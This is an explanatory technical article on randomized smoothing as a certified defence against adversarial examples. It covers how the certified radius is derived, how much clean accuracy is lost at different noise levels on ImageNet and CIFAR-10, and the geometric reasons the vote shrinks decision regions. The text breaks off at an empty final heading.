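# The accuracy cost of randomized smoothing and its effect on the gap between training and test accuracy

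## What is randomized smoothing, and which accuracies are compared?

Randomized smoothing turns a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into categories, into a new classifier whose predictions provably stay the same when someone alters the input by a small amount. The new classifier adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most frequent answer. On unaltered images, it usually makes more mistakes than an undefended network does, and the loss of accuracy grows with the amount of noise.

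Randomized smoothing defends against adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small change deliberately chosen to make a classifier give a wrong answer. An attacker can usually make a network misclassify a photograph it had classified correctly by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers proposed many heuristic defences, but stronger attacks broke most of them, and part of the field turned to defences that come with a proof. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the form of the method that later papers still start from.

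The procedure needs two ingredients: an existing classifier f, called the base classifier, and a noise level σ. To classify an input x:

1. Draw Gaussian noise ε, which means one independent random number for each coordinate of the input (for an image, each colour value of each pixel), with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
2. Add the noise to x, run the base classifier on the noisy copy and record the class it returns.
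3. Repeat with fresh noise, many times over, and count the votes for each class.
4. Return the class with the most votes if its lead is too large to be luck. Otherwise abstain, that is, make no prediction.

With an unlimited number of votes the fourth step would never be in doubt (exact ties aside), and the outcome would be the smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = argmax over c of P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

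In words, g returns the class that f is most likely to return on a noisy copy of x. The noise level is a setting of g and is the same for every input.

### From a vote to a guarantee

Write p for the share of noisy copies of x that the base classifier assigns to the winning class, and suppose that p is above one half. For two classes, Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same answer at every point closer to x than

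R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here R is the certified radius and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. Distance means Euclidean distance (the ℓ2 norm), which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by its full range of 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

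The proof turns on a worst case. Suppose an attacker shifts the input from x to x + δ. The cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, and the prediction survives as long as f still assigns more than half of the shifted cloud to the winning class. All we know about f is that it assigns a share p of the original cloud to that class. So which f, among all those that fit this one fact, gives the winning class the smallest share of the shifted cloud? Such an f should place its winning votes at points that are common in the original cloud and rare in the shifted one. For two Gaussians of equal spread, the ratio of the shifted density to the original density rises steadily in the direction of δ, so the best places lie as far back as possible, on the side away from the shift. The worst f is therefore a half-space: everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ goes to the winning class, everything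 beyond it to the other. (This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from the theory of hypothesis testing, in geometric form.)

Once the boundary is flat, the rest is one-dimensional. For the half-space to hold a share p of the original cloud, its boundary must lie a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of x. A shift of length ‖δ‖ towards the boundary leaves the winning class with a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half exactly as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). The certified radius is simply the distance to the boundary in the least favourable case.

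If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the certified radius R is about 0.64, enough to cover a change of 16 levels in each of 100 pixels. If an attacker shifts the image by 0.3, the winning class still has at least 75% of the votes. At 0.64, that worst-case share falls to one half and the guarantee ends. An image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 3,072 coordinates, so at σ = 0.5 the typical noise vector has a length of nearly 28, more than forty times the certified radius.

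With more than two classes the full formula also uses the runner-up's share q:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

In practice, most work replaces q with 1 − p, as if every losing vote went to a single rival, which gives the two-class formula again. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) describes the result as simpler and a bit loose. How loose it is depends on how the votes are split. With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 60% and 20% for the top two classes, the full formula gives a radius of 0.27 and the short one gives 0.13. But Cohen and colleagues found that the losing votes tend to gather on one runner-up, so the difference is usually smaller than in this example.

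Large radii need a large σ because Φ⁻¹(p), the other factor in the formula, grows so slowly. It is 1.28 for a vote share of 90%, 2.33 for 99% and 3.09 for 99.9%. To double the radius of 0.64 at the same σ, the base classifier would have to agree on about 99.5% of noisy copies instead of 90%. Doubling σ would also double the radius if agreement stayed at 90%, but agreement usually falls because heavier noise hides more of the image, and this is where the loss of accuracy starts.

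Randomized smoothing predates the work of Cohen and colleagues. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) traces the history of its guarantees. Lecuyer and colleagues derived the first from differential privacy, and Li and colleagues derived a better one from Rényi divergence, but both were loose. Cohen and colleagues then proved the first guarantee that cannot be improved. Salman and colleagues reached the same radius by another route in 2019. They showed that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the input, changes by at most d/σ when the input moves a distance d. The prediction is safe until this value falls to zero, so the input must move at least σΦ⁻¹(p) before the prediction can change.

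"No one can improve" holds only if the vote shares at x are the only information about f. In that case, for any shift longer than R, some base classifier fits those shares and changes its answer. Certified figures are lower bounds on robustness, and a particular network may be far more robust than its certificate. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier on the real line whose smoothed version returns one class everywhere, so no attack could succeed, yet the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero. In exchange, the proof needs no assumption about f, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still gives this as the method's distinguishing property, calling smoothing model-agnostic because it applies to any classifier as it stands.

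### Counting a finite number of votes

Cohen and colleagues estimate p by sampling because it cannot be computed exactly for a neural network. They use separate procedures for predicting and for certifying.

Prediction takes relatively little computation. The procedure classifies n noisy copies of the input, finds the two classes with the most votes and tests whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split between them. If the test cannot rule this out at a chosen failure rate α, the classifier abstains. With α = 0.001 and 100 copies, if all the votes go to two classes, the leading class needs at least 67. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with σ = 0.25, the classifier abstained on 12% of test images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. The share of correct predictions rose only from 65% to 69% over the same range, so most of the images on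 which it abstained with 100 copies were ones that the smoothed classifier gets wrong anyway.

Certifying a radius takes many more votes. A first batch of 100 copies is used only to guess the winning class. A second batch, of 100,000 in the standard set-up, gives a lower confidence bound on that class's share, and this bound replaces p in the formula for R. If the bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains. The chance of issuing a false certificate for a given input is at most α, or 0.1%. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported that certification took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that it still typically requires tens of thousands of passes through the network per input.

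Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the confidence bound on p is about 0.99993, which certifies a radius of roughly 3.8σ. At σ = 0.5 the maximum is therefore about 1.9, however good the network is. This is another reason why large radii require large σ.

### Noise training and voting are separate steps

The guarantee holds however the base classifier was trained. But it is of little use when the answer is wrong, and networks trained only on clean images tend to do badly on noisy ones. Cohen and colleagues, following Lecuyer and colleagues, therefore train the base classifier on noisy copies of the training images, with the same σ that the vote will use later. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes adding Gaussian noise to every training image, fitting the network, and then converting it into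 a smoothed classifier at test time by voting.

Noise training changes the network's weights, while voting changes only how the network's predictions are made. Either can be used without the other, so there are four possible classifiers: an ordinary network, a noise-trained network that classifies the clean image once, an ordinary network with voting, and the usual combination of noise training and voting. Papers often call the combination "randomized smoothing" and compare it with the ordinary network. Because that comparison changes both the training and the prediction method, the drop in accuracy could come from either.

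Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) were among the researchers who studied noise training and the vote separately, in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*. They point out that certification follows directly from the vote, not from the training, and they measured networks with each step removed in turn. Lin and colleagues list noise training, not the vote, as the part of the standard recipe that can reduce accuracy on clean inputs. They add that noise training makes smoothing less useful as a defence to add to a finished network, because the owner has to retrain the network first.

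### The accuracies

Authors use the word "accuracy" for different percentages. The main ones differ in which classifier makes the prediction, which inputs it is given, and what counts as a success.

| Accuracy | Classifier | Inputs | An input counts as right when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | base or smoothed | test inputs, without attack | the prediction matches the label |
| Training accuracy | base or smoothed | training inputs, without attack or added noise | the prediction matches the label |
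| Noisy accuracy | base | single noisy copies | the prediction on that one copy matches the label |
| Certified accuracy at radius r | smoothed | test inputs, without attack | the prediction matches the label and its certified radius is at least r |

Papers also call clean accuracy standard, natural or benign accuracy. A clean input is one that no attacker has altered, though the smoothed classifier still adds noise to it before taking the vote. The training accuracy reported during noise training is normally a noisy accuracy on the training set, because it comes from a single prediction on each noisy copy. Gao and colleagues use clean training inputs when they compare training with test accuracy.

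Certified accuracy depends on the radius. For the ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues report 57% at radius 0, 46% at 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 29% at 1.5. At 2.0 it is zero, because that radius is above the sampling ceiling of 1.9. The value at radius 0 is equal or close to the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy. It can be lower because the certification procedure abstains whenever it cannot establish an outright majority, and abstentions count as failures. If an image's votes split 45, 30 and 25, for example, g may well classify it correctly, but the certification procedure will abstain. This may account for part of a small discrepancy at σ = 0.25, where clean accuracy is 67% under the certification procedure and 69% under the prediction procedure with 10,000 copies.

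Ideally, a defender would know the share of test inputs on which no change within radius r can cause an error. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) defines certified test error in these terms but, because it is hard to compute directly, estimates a radius for each input, much as Cohen and colleagues did. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true share, while adversarial accuracy, the share of inputs that survive one particular attack, is an upper bound because a better attack might succeed where this one failed. Gao and colleagues report adversarial accuracy, so their robustness figures and those of Cohen and colleagues are not interchangeable.

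Noisy accuracy needs the most care, because the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy can be much higher. If a base classifier is right on 60% of the noisy copies of every input, its noisy accuracy is 60%, but the correct class wins every vote, so the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy is 100%. The base classifier's errors do reduce the certified radius, which is only 0.13 at σ = 0.5. With 100 votes per input, the prediction procedure would also abstain about nine times in ten, because it requires 67 votes for one class and the correct class gets about 60. With 1,000 votes, it would hardly ever abstain.

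Voting can also make the smoothed classifier less accurate than the base classifier is on noisy inputs. Suppose the base classifier is right on all noisy copies of 40% of the inputs and on 49% of the copies of each other input, with every wrong vote going to the same rival class. Noisy accuracy is then 69%, but the smoothed classifier is right on only 40% of inputs. The effect of voting depends on how the errors are spread across inputs. Voting corrects the errors on an input if they are a minority of its copies, but if most copies get the same wrong class, the smoothed classifier returns that class. In general, the smoothed classifier can fail on an input only if at least half of that input's noisy copies are misclassified, so its error rate is at most twice the noisy error rate.

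### The generalisation gap and the two kinds of error

The generalisation gap is a classifier's training accuracy minus its test accuracy, both measured on clean inputs. A network that correctly classifies 98% of its training images and 80% of its test images has a gap of 18 percentage points. Gao and colleagues observe that the gap narrows as the noise level rises, and they treat the gap as a "proxy" for the estimation error, which nobody can measure directly.

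That term comes from a standard way of splitting up a classifier's error. A learning method chooses from a hypothesis class, the set of classifiers that it is able to produce. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, define the approximation error as the lowest error that any member of the class achieves on the whole population of inputs, training set or not. It is the cost of restricting the choice to that class, and more data cannot reduce it. The estimation error is whatever the chosen classifier adds on top. It arises because the learner has only a finite sample to go by and may miss the best member. A richer class tends to lower the approximation error and raise the estimation error; a poorer class tends to do the reverse. (Some authors first subtract the error that no classifier whatever could avoid. Lafon and Thomas (2024), in *Understanding the Double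 Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, follow this convention. It shifts the approximation error by a constant and leaves the estimation error as it is.)

Using the gap as a stand-in is common practice. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) describes training performance and the generalisation gap as estimators of the approximation error and the estimation error respectively. A line of algebra shows what the substitution leaves out. Treating test error as the error on the whole population, and adding and subtracting the approximation error, gives

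gap = test error − training error = estimation error + (approximation error − training error).

The two quantities are equal only if the term in brackets is zero. Suppose the best classifier in the class has an error of 10%. If a learner returns a classifier with 20% test error and 2% training error, its estimation error is 10 points and its gap is 18 points. If another learner returns a classifier with 25% test error and 24% training error, its estimation error is larger, at 15 points, but its gap is only 1 point.

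Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David define the estimation error for a learner that picks the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the training set. Such a learner would not return a classifier with 24% error when one with about 10% was available. For it, the bracket is never negative on average, so the gap errs on the high side. Lafon and Thomas use a separate term, optimisation error, for the shortfall of a learner that does not reach the minimum. The second learner, which trains on noise and then takes a vote, does not aim at that minimum. Its training step minimises a smooth loss on noisy copies, and the vote then changes the predictions without using the training labels. Its gap can therefore be small even when it is far from the best classifier in the class.

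The theorem that connects gaps with estimation error is of limited help in interpreting experiments. In the version that Lafon and Thomas prove, the estimation error of an exact minimiser is at most twice the largest difference between training error and true error in the hypothesis class. An experiment measures this difference only for the classifier that training returned, and that gap can be small even when the largest one is not.

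## How much clean accuracy does smoothing cost?

On ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues have a clean accuracy of 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.50 and 44% at σ = 1.00. An undefended network of the same design has an accuracy of about 76%, so smoothing loses roughly 9, 19 and 32 percentage points. The same noise levels reduce clean accuracy more on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes.

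| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy, ImageNet | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| none (undefended network) | about 76% | about 94% |
| 0.12 | – | 83% |
| 0.25 | 67% | 77% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 66% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 47% |

The base classifiers are residual networks, a standard design for image classification, with 50 layers for ImageNet and 110 for CIFAR-10. Cohen and colleagues trained a separate network for each noise level and ran the certification procedure with the standard 100,000 votes per image. They ran it on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and on 500 ImageNet validation images, taking every hundredth image in the set.

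Cohen and colleagues also trained undefended networks, but they show the networks' accuracy only as a curve in a plot. The table therefore uses the accuracy of the pretrained ResNet-50 in torchvision, the software library that supplied their architecture, for ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, it uses a typical accuracy for undefended 110-layer residual networks. Either figure may differ from the accuracy of the network they trained by about a percentage point, which matters little for losses of this size.

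On CIFAR-10, even light noise of σ = 0.12 lowers accuracy by about 11 points and nearly triples the error rate, from 6% to 17%. With 100,000 votes, this noise level cannot certify any radius above 0.46. After that, each doubling of the noise lowers accuracy by more than the previous doubling: about 6 points from 0.12 to 0.25, 11 from 0.25 to 0.50 and 19 from 0.50 to 1.00. At σ = 1.00 the classifier is wrong on more than half of the images, though it is still far more accurate than random guessing, which would get 10% right (and 0.1% on ImageNet). These figures are for networks trained on noisy images and then used with voting; voting with a network trained without noise is far less accurate.

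### Later measurements

In 2026, Lin and colleagues measured the plain method again as a baseline for their own, with σ = 0.50 and 100,000 votes. Clean accuracy was 63.4% on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer residual network, compared with 66% in 2019, and 56.5% on ImageNet, compared with 57%. Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was also close to what Cohen and colleagues had reported, at 21.8% compared with 22% on CIFAR-10 and 34.6% compared with 37% on ImageNet.

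The accuracy of the plain method has varied by no more than about three points over seven years. The CIFAR-10 difference is too large to be chance if both teams used the full test set, and the most likely cause is differences in training. On ImageNet the results agree, but Lin and colleagues used a different network, a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). Undefended transformers of this size are usually more accurate than a ResNet-50. If theirs was, its accuracy fell by more than 19 points to reach the same 57%.

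Some recent baselines labelled "randomized smoothing" differ from the plain method. The baseline in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, before classifying it. With 10,000 votes, it reaches 86.6% on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25 and 73.5% at σ = 0.50, well above the plain method, so using these figures as the plain baseline would greatly understate the loss. At σ = 1.00, however, the classifier reaches only 48.0%, one percentage point more than the 2019 network.

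### What can distort the comparison

Each ImageNet figure comes from only 500 test images, so its margin of error is about four points either way at 95% confidence. The loss at σ = 0.25 could be as small as 5 points or as large as 13. The differences between the three noise levels are more reliable, since Cohen and colleagues used the same 500 images each time and a hard sample would lower all three figures. The sample contains at most half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, too few to identify which classes lose the most accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the margin of error is only about one point.

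Abstentions can distort the figures further. Cohen and colleagues count them as errors, which is fair when the alternative is a network that always answers. If they had counted only the images that the classifier answers, its accuracy at σ = 0.25 on ImageNet would have risen from 65% to 74% with 100 votes, but only from 69% to 70% with 10,000. The classifier would have seemed more accurate with fewer votes because it would have skipped more of the hard images, and at 74% it would have looked almost as good as the undefended network. With 100,000 votes, the choice of statistical procedure hardly affects clean accuracy. When Lin and colleagues tried a way of bounding the winner's share that took between an eighth and a fifth of the time, clean accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points.

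Summary tables often report results for the best σ at each radius, as the main ImageNet table of Cohen and colleagues does. It lists certified accuracies of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0, but no single classifier achieves all four. The classifier that reaches 49% at radius 0.5 has a clean accuracy of 67%, while the one that reaches 12% at radius 3.0 has a clean accuracy of 44%.

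The same table must contain an error in its entry for radius 2.0. It lists the 19% certified accuracy under σ = 0.50, which has a clean accuracy of 57%, but that radius is above the sampling ceiling for σ = 0.50. The detailed results in the paper's appendix list the 19% under σ = 1.00, which has a clean accuracy of 44%. Certifying a radius of 2.0 on ImageNet therefore lowers clean accuracy by about 32 points, rather than the 19 points implied by the main table.

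The meaning of σ depends on whether the noise is added before or after the input is standardised. Image classifiers usually standardise their input by subtracting the average colour value and dividing by the standard deviation, which is about 0.2 on CIFAR-10 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues add the noise first, so their σ and radii are on the original pixel scale. Noise with σ = 0.50 added after standardising would amount to only 0.10 on that scale. This is lighter than the lightest noise in the table above, so clean accuracy would be 83% or more instead of 66%, and the certified radii would be a fifth as large.

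Cohen and colleagues had to switch conventions when they compared smoothing with a method by Wong and colleagues, whose networks expected standardised images. The σ of 0.6 in that comparison corresponds to about 0.135 elsewhere in their paper. Two papers can therefore report very different accuracy losses at the same σ and still have consistent results.

### How certified accuracy can hide the loss

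Many papers judge a smoothed classifier mainly by its certified accuracy at some chosen radius. On that measure a large loss of clean accuracy can vanish. The CIFAR-10 results of Cohen and colleagues contain three cases where doubling the noise (or nearly so) leaves certified accuracy almost unchanged:

| Change in σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 to 0.25 | 60% to 61% at radius 0.25 | 83% to 77% |
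| 0.25 to 0.50 | 42% to 43% at radius 0.5 | 77% to 66% |
| 0.50 to 1.00 | 22% to 22% at radius 1.0 | 66% to 47% |

In the last row, clean accuracy falls by 19 percentage points, but certified accuracy at radius 1.0 stays almost the same because two effects offset each other. The heavier noise lowers the vote shares and makes the classifier wrong on more images. But under the formula for the certified radius, it also lowers the vote share an image needs to earn a radius of 1.0, from 97.7% at σ = 0.50 to 84.1% at σ = 1.00. Of the correctly classified images, 33% reach that radius at the lower noise level and 47% at the higher one.

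At larger radii, more noise raises certified accuracy because it makes the certification threshold easier to meet. Certified accuracy at radius 1.5 rises from 8% at σ = 0.50 to 14% at σ = 1.00, so a paper that reported only this radius would make the noisier classifier look better. It is better for some purposes. A defender who expects attacks of that size gains guaranteed protection for 6 more images in every hundred, but the classifier gets 19 more wrong when there is no attack.

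The trade-off is starker for Sun and colleagues' denoising classifier on CIFAR-10. At radius 0.75, its certified accuracy is 38.2% with σ = 0.50 and 35.3% with σ = 0.25. Choosing σ = 0.50 would gain about 3 points of certified accuracy at that radius but lose 13 points of clean accuracy.

The average certified radius, another popular measure, has the same weakness. It covers all test images and counts misclassified ones as zero. Misclassifying an image that had a small radius therefore barely lowers the average, and larger radii on other images easily make up for the loss. Cohen and colleagues' certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 give an estimated average of roughly 0.4 at σ = 0.25 and a little over 0.5 at σ = 0.50, even though clean accuracy falls by 11 points.

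The loss is easier to see on ImageNet. Raising σ from 0.50 to 1.00 lowers certified accuracy at every radius up to 1.5 that Cohen and colleagues report. It falls from 46% to 38% at radius 0.5, from 37% to 33% at 1.0 and from 29% to 26% at 1.5. The heavier noise gives higher certified accuracy only at radii too large for σ = 0.50 to certify with the number of samples used. On both data sets, the cost in clean accuracy is visible only if the figure at radius 0 is reported with the others.

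### Image resolution

The same σ reduces clean accuracy more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, even though ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes, probably partly because ImageNet images are larger. Cohen and colleagues show a photograph of a hummingbird at 56 by 56 and at 224 by 224 pixels, both with noise of σ = 0.50. The bird is easy to recognise in the large version and hard to make out in the small one. In a large image, many neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information, and their independent noise averages out.

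They prove this by converting any smoothed classifier for small images with noise level σ into one for images with twice the width and height. The new classifier adds noise of level 2σ, replaces each two-by-two block of pixels with its average, and passes the result to the small-image classifier. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the small-image classifier receives noise of level σ, as it was built to. The vote and the clean accuracy stay the same, but the certified radius doubles because the noise level does. A network that works on the large image directly can also use the fine detail that averaging removes, so it may do better.

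By the same arithmetic, averaging a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photograph with σ = 1.00 down to CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 pixels would leave noise of only about 0.14. That is close to the lightest CIFAR-10 setting, which lowers clean accuracy by 11 points, yet σ = 1.00 on ImageNet lowers it by about 32 points. Telling 1,000 classes apart presumably requires detail that the noise hides and averaging cannot restore. The two data sets differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of resolution, which would require an experiment with the same images at several sizes.

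Doubling the radius also adds less protection than it seems to. If an attacker darkens a patch of the small image, the same change in the large image covers four times as many pixels and has twice the Euclidean length. A radius of 1.0 at the higher resolution therefore protects against the same darkening as a radius of 0.5 at the lower one. Higher resolution reduces the loss of accuracy at a given σ or radius, but this construction does not reduce the loss required to protect against a given visible change.

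### A case outside image classification

Nearly all measurements of the accuracy loss come from images. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) measures it in network security. The base classifiers are two language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which Li fine-tuned to identify the type of attack, if any, from a written description of a network connection. Li adds noise only to features that an attacker can set, such as packet sizes and port numbers. In the CIC-IDS-2018 data set, these are 14 of the 25 features.

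Before noise training, clean accuracy on this data set was about 84%. After noise training and smoothing, it was 82%, 81% and 78% for LLaMA3-8B at σ = 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00, and 79%, 81% and 74% for Qwen3-8B. These losses of 2 to 10 points are much smaller than on images, but σ here measures noise on rescaled traffic features, so its values are not comparable with those for noise on pixels. The evidence is also thin, because Li tested only 160 connections with 200 votes each. That leaves a margin of error of about six points, and only the largest of the six losses exceeds it.

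On a second data set, HIKARI-2021, the smoothed Qwen3-8B classified all 120 test connections correctly at every noise level, so smoothing did not measurably reduce accuracy. Li describes the features of the data set's three classes as distinctive. When classes differ that much, noise can change an input a lot before it starts to resemble the wrong class.

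## Why does a vote over noisy copies overturn correct predictions?

A smoothed classifier can misclassify an image that its base classifier gets right, because the vote counts the base classifier's predictions on noisy copies of the image, not its prediction on the image itself. Each copy counts as a vote for the class whose decision region contains it, where a class's decision region is the set of inputs that the base classifier assigns to that class. The correct class wins only if its region contains more of the copies than any other class's region. For a fixed base classifier, this depends on the shape of the region.

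### Flat boundaries stay put and curved ones move

Suppose an image lies at distance t from a flat boundary between two classes, on the correct side. The correct class then receives a share Φ(t/σ) of the votes, as in the proof of the certified radius. This share is above one half for every positive t, however large σ is, so smoothing leaves a two-class linear classifier unchanged, as Cohen and colleagues show.

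Suppose instead that the boundary is a circle of radius 1 around the correct class, and the image lies 0.9 from the centre. At σ = 0.5, a flat boundary 0.1 from the image would leave the correct class with 58% of the votes. The circular boundary leaves it with 47%, because noisy copies can also escape at the sides and across the far edge. The smoothed classifier therefore misclassifies an image that the base classifier gets right. If the disc were a ball in ten dimensions, the correct class would receive only 2% of the votes.

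The same thing happens at the edge of any convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Each point on the edge lies on a flat surface that has the whole region on one side. Everything on that side would together receive exactly half the votes at that point, so a region that fills only part of it receives less than half. With two classes, the vote therefore gives the entire edge of any convex region that is not a half-space to the surrounding class, at every noise level.

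Smoothing can shrink the region assigned to a class without reducing accuracy. If the base classifier wrongly assigns a small, isolated region of inputs to some class, the vote reassigns those inputs to the surrounding class and corrects the error, which is how smoothing removes many adversarial examples. Accuracy falls only when the vote introduces more errors than it corrects.

### How fast does a bounded region shrink?

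Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, proved how much noise is enough to shrink a region or remove it altogether. The simplest case is a class whose region is a ball of radius R in d dimensions, with a rival class everywhere outside. The centre receives a larger share of the votes than any other point, so the region survives as long as the centre keeps its class. A noisy copy of the centre stays in the ball if the noise vector is no longer than R. The squared length of that vector, divided by σ², follows the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of d squared standard normal variables. The centre therefore keeps its class while

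P(χ² with d degrees of freedom ≤ R²/σ²) > 1/2.

For R = 1, the region vanishes near σ = 0.65 in 3 dimensions and near σ = 0.14 in 50 dimensions. The table compares these exact values with the noise levels at which two theorems of Mohapatra and colleagues begin to apply.

| Dimensions | Region vanishes at (exact) | Theorem 3 guarantees shrinking above | Theorem 4 guarantees vanishing above |
|---|---|---|---|
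| 3 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 image) | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.026 |

Dimension matters because every coordinate adds its own noise. The typical noise vector has a length of about σ√d, and the ball has to be at least that large to hold most copies of its centre. In high dimensions the noise is also nearly at right angles to any fixed direction, so a copy of a point at distance s from the centre ends up at a distance of about √(s² + dσ²). It stays inside if that is less than R, which gives the smoothed region a radius of roughly

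√(R² − dσ²).

If a classifier assigns one class to a ball of radius 28 in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, smoothing shrinks the ball's radius to about 27 at σ = 0.12, 24 at σ = 0.25 and 4 at σ = 0.50. The region disappears just above σ = 0.505. The class's share of the votes at the centre falls abruptly, from 99% at σ = 0.49 to 1% at σ = 0.52.

The two theorems give sufficient conditions. With c classes, Theorem 3 guarantees that a bounded region shrinks if

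σ > R√c / √(2(d − 1)),

and Theorem 4 guarantees that it vanishes if

σ > R√c / √d.

Here R is the radius of the smallest ball containing the region, and "shrinks" means that the smoothed region fits into a smaller ball. The region can have any shape, including separate pieces. Enlarging a region can only add votes for its class, so as the noise increases, a region inside a ball vanishes no later than the ball does.

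For two classes, Theorem 3 is much weaker than the geometry allows. A ball shrinks at every noise level, but the theorem applies only when σ is slightly larger than the value at which the ball vanishes. Theorem 4 requires about 25% more noise than necessary in 3 dimensions and about 40% more in 50.

The factor √c arises because a class can win a vote among c classes with little more than 1/c of the votes. Mohapatra and colleagues count a point as part of the smoothed region whenever the class's share there is at least 1/c, the most generous threshold possible. In high dimensions, using 1/c instead of one half barely changes the exact answer, because the share falls so abruptly as σ grows. For ten classes, 3,072 dimensions and R = 1, the share at the centre falls below one tenth at σ = 0.018, and it falls below one half at the same value to three decimals. Theorem 4 guarantees a share below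 one tenth only once σ reaches 0.057.

The certified radius at the centre of a ball first grows with σ, then falls to zero as the region vanishes. Mohapatra and colleagues use this to explain their CIFAR-10 measurements, in which the average certified radius rises from 0.28 at σ = 0.12 to about 0.5 at σ = 0.50 and 1.00, then falls to 0.32 at σ = 3.00. Among correctly classified images, the average increases throughout, from 0.34 to 1.80. These results fit the geometric explanation but are weak evidence for it, because any large enough loss of accuracy would also lower the overall average.

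### Narrow regions that never end

A region can extend to infinity and still be too narrow to hold the noise. Mohapatra and colleagues study regions that fit inside a circular cone, with an angle θ between its axis and its side. By their Theorem 5, such a region retreats from the tip under heavy enough noise if

tan θ < √((d − 1) / (2c ln(c − 1))).

The condition is easy to meet. It allows any angle up to 83.2° for CIFAR-10, 76.7° for MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) and 75.2° for ImageNet, compared with 90° for a half-space. With two classes, the logarithm is zero, so every cone narrower than a half-space qualifies.

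A cone-shaped decision region never vanishes under smoothing, because far enough along its axis it is wide enough to hold any cloud of noisy copies, but its tip retreats by a distance proportional to σ (Theorem 6). Because a cone has the same shape at every scale, doubling σ doubles this distance. Theorem 7 gives a lower bound on the rate of retreat, which for two classes is √((d − 1)/2) / (2 tan θ), or about 20 units of distance per unit of σ for a 45° cone in 3,072 dimensions. The true rate is about 55, since the sideways part of the noise has a length of about 55σ and the cone must be that wide to hold it. At σ = 0.5, every input within about 28 units of the tip along the axis changes class.

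The certified radius is also a smaller fraction of the distance to the side of the cone when the cone is narrow. Mohapatra and colleagues calculated this fraction for a point on the axis of a cone in 25 dimensions. At the most favourable noise level, it was 0.84 for θ = 80° and at most 0.49 for θ = 10°.

Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022), who mainly study noise that varies by input, trained a small network on points in the plane, with one class filling a thin slice of a circle and the other class the rest. Smoothing visibly shrank the thin class's region once σ reached 1 and left almost none of it at σ = 4. They then built similar data in up to 400 dimensions, with one class inside a narrow cone, and trained without noise. At σ = 1.0, clean accuracy was 86% in 18 dimensions and 83% in 60. At σ = 2.0, it was 71% in 180 dimensions and 62% in 400. The direction of the effect agrees with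 the theorems, though they chose these data so that the cone would shrink quickly.

### Votes without a majority

With more than two classes, the correct class can lose its majority without another class gaining one. This happens where the regions of several classes meet and the noisy copies fall in all of them. Súkeník and colleagues counted such cases for noise-trained classifiers whose accuracies on CIFAR-10 match those of Cohen and colleagues.

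| Noise level σ | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 81.4% | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| 0.25 | 74.8% | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| 0.50 | 65.2% | 16.6% | 18.2% |
| 1.00 | 47.2% | 29.0% | 23.8% |

Accuracy falls by 34 points between the lowest and highest noise levels. Abstentions account for 25 of those points and wrong answers for 9. On some of the images where no class has a majority, the correct class may still have the most votes. Súkeník and colleagues suggest estimating the runner-up's share separately, which would recover part of the loss. The rest of the loss under heavy noise comes more often from votes split among several classes than from a clear majority for a wrong class.

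### Which classes lose most?

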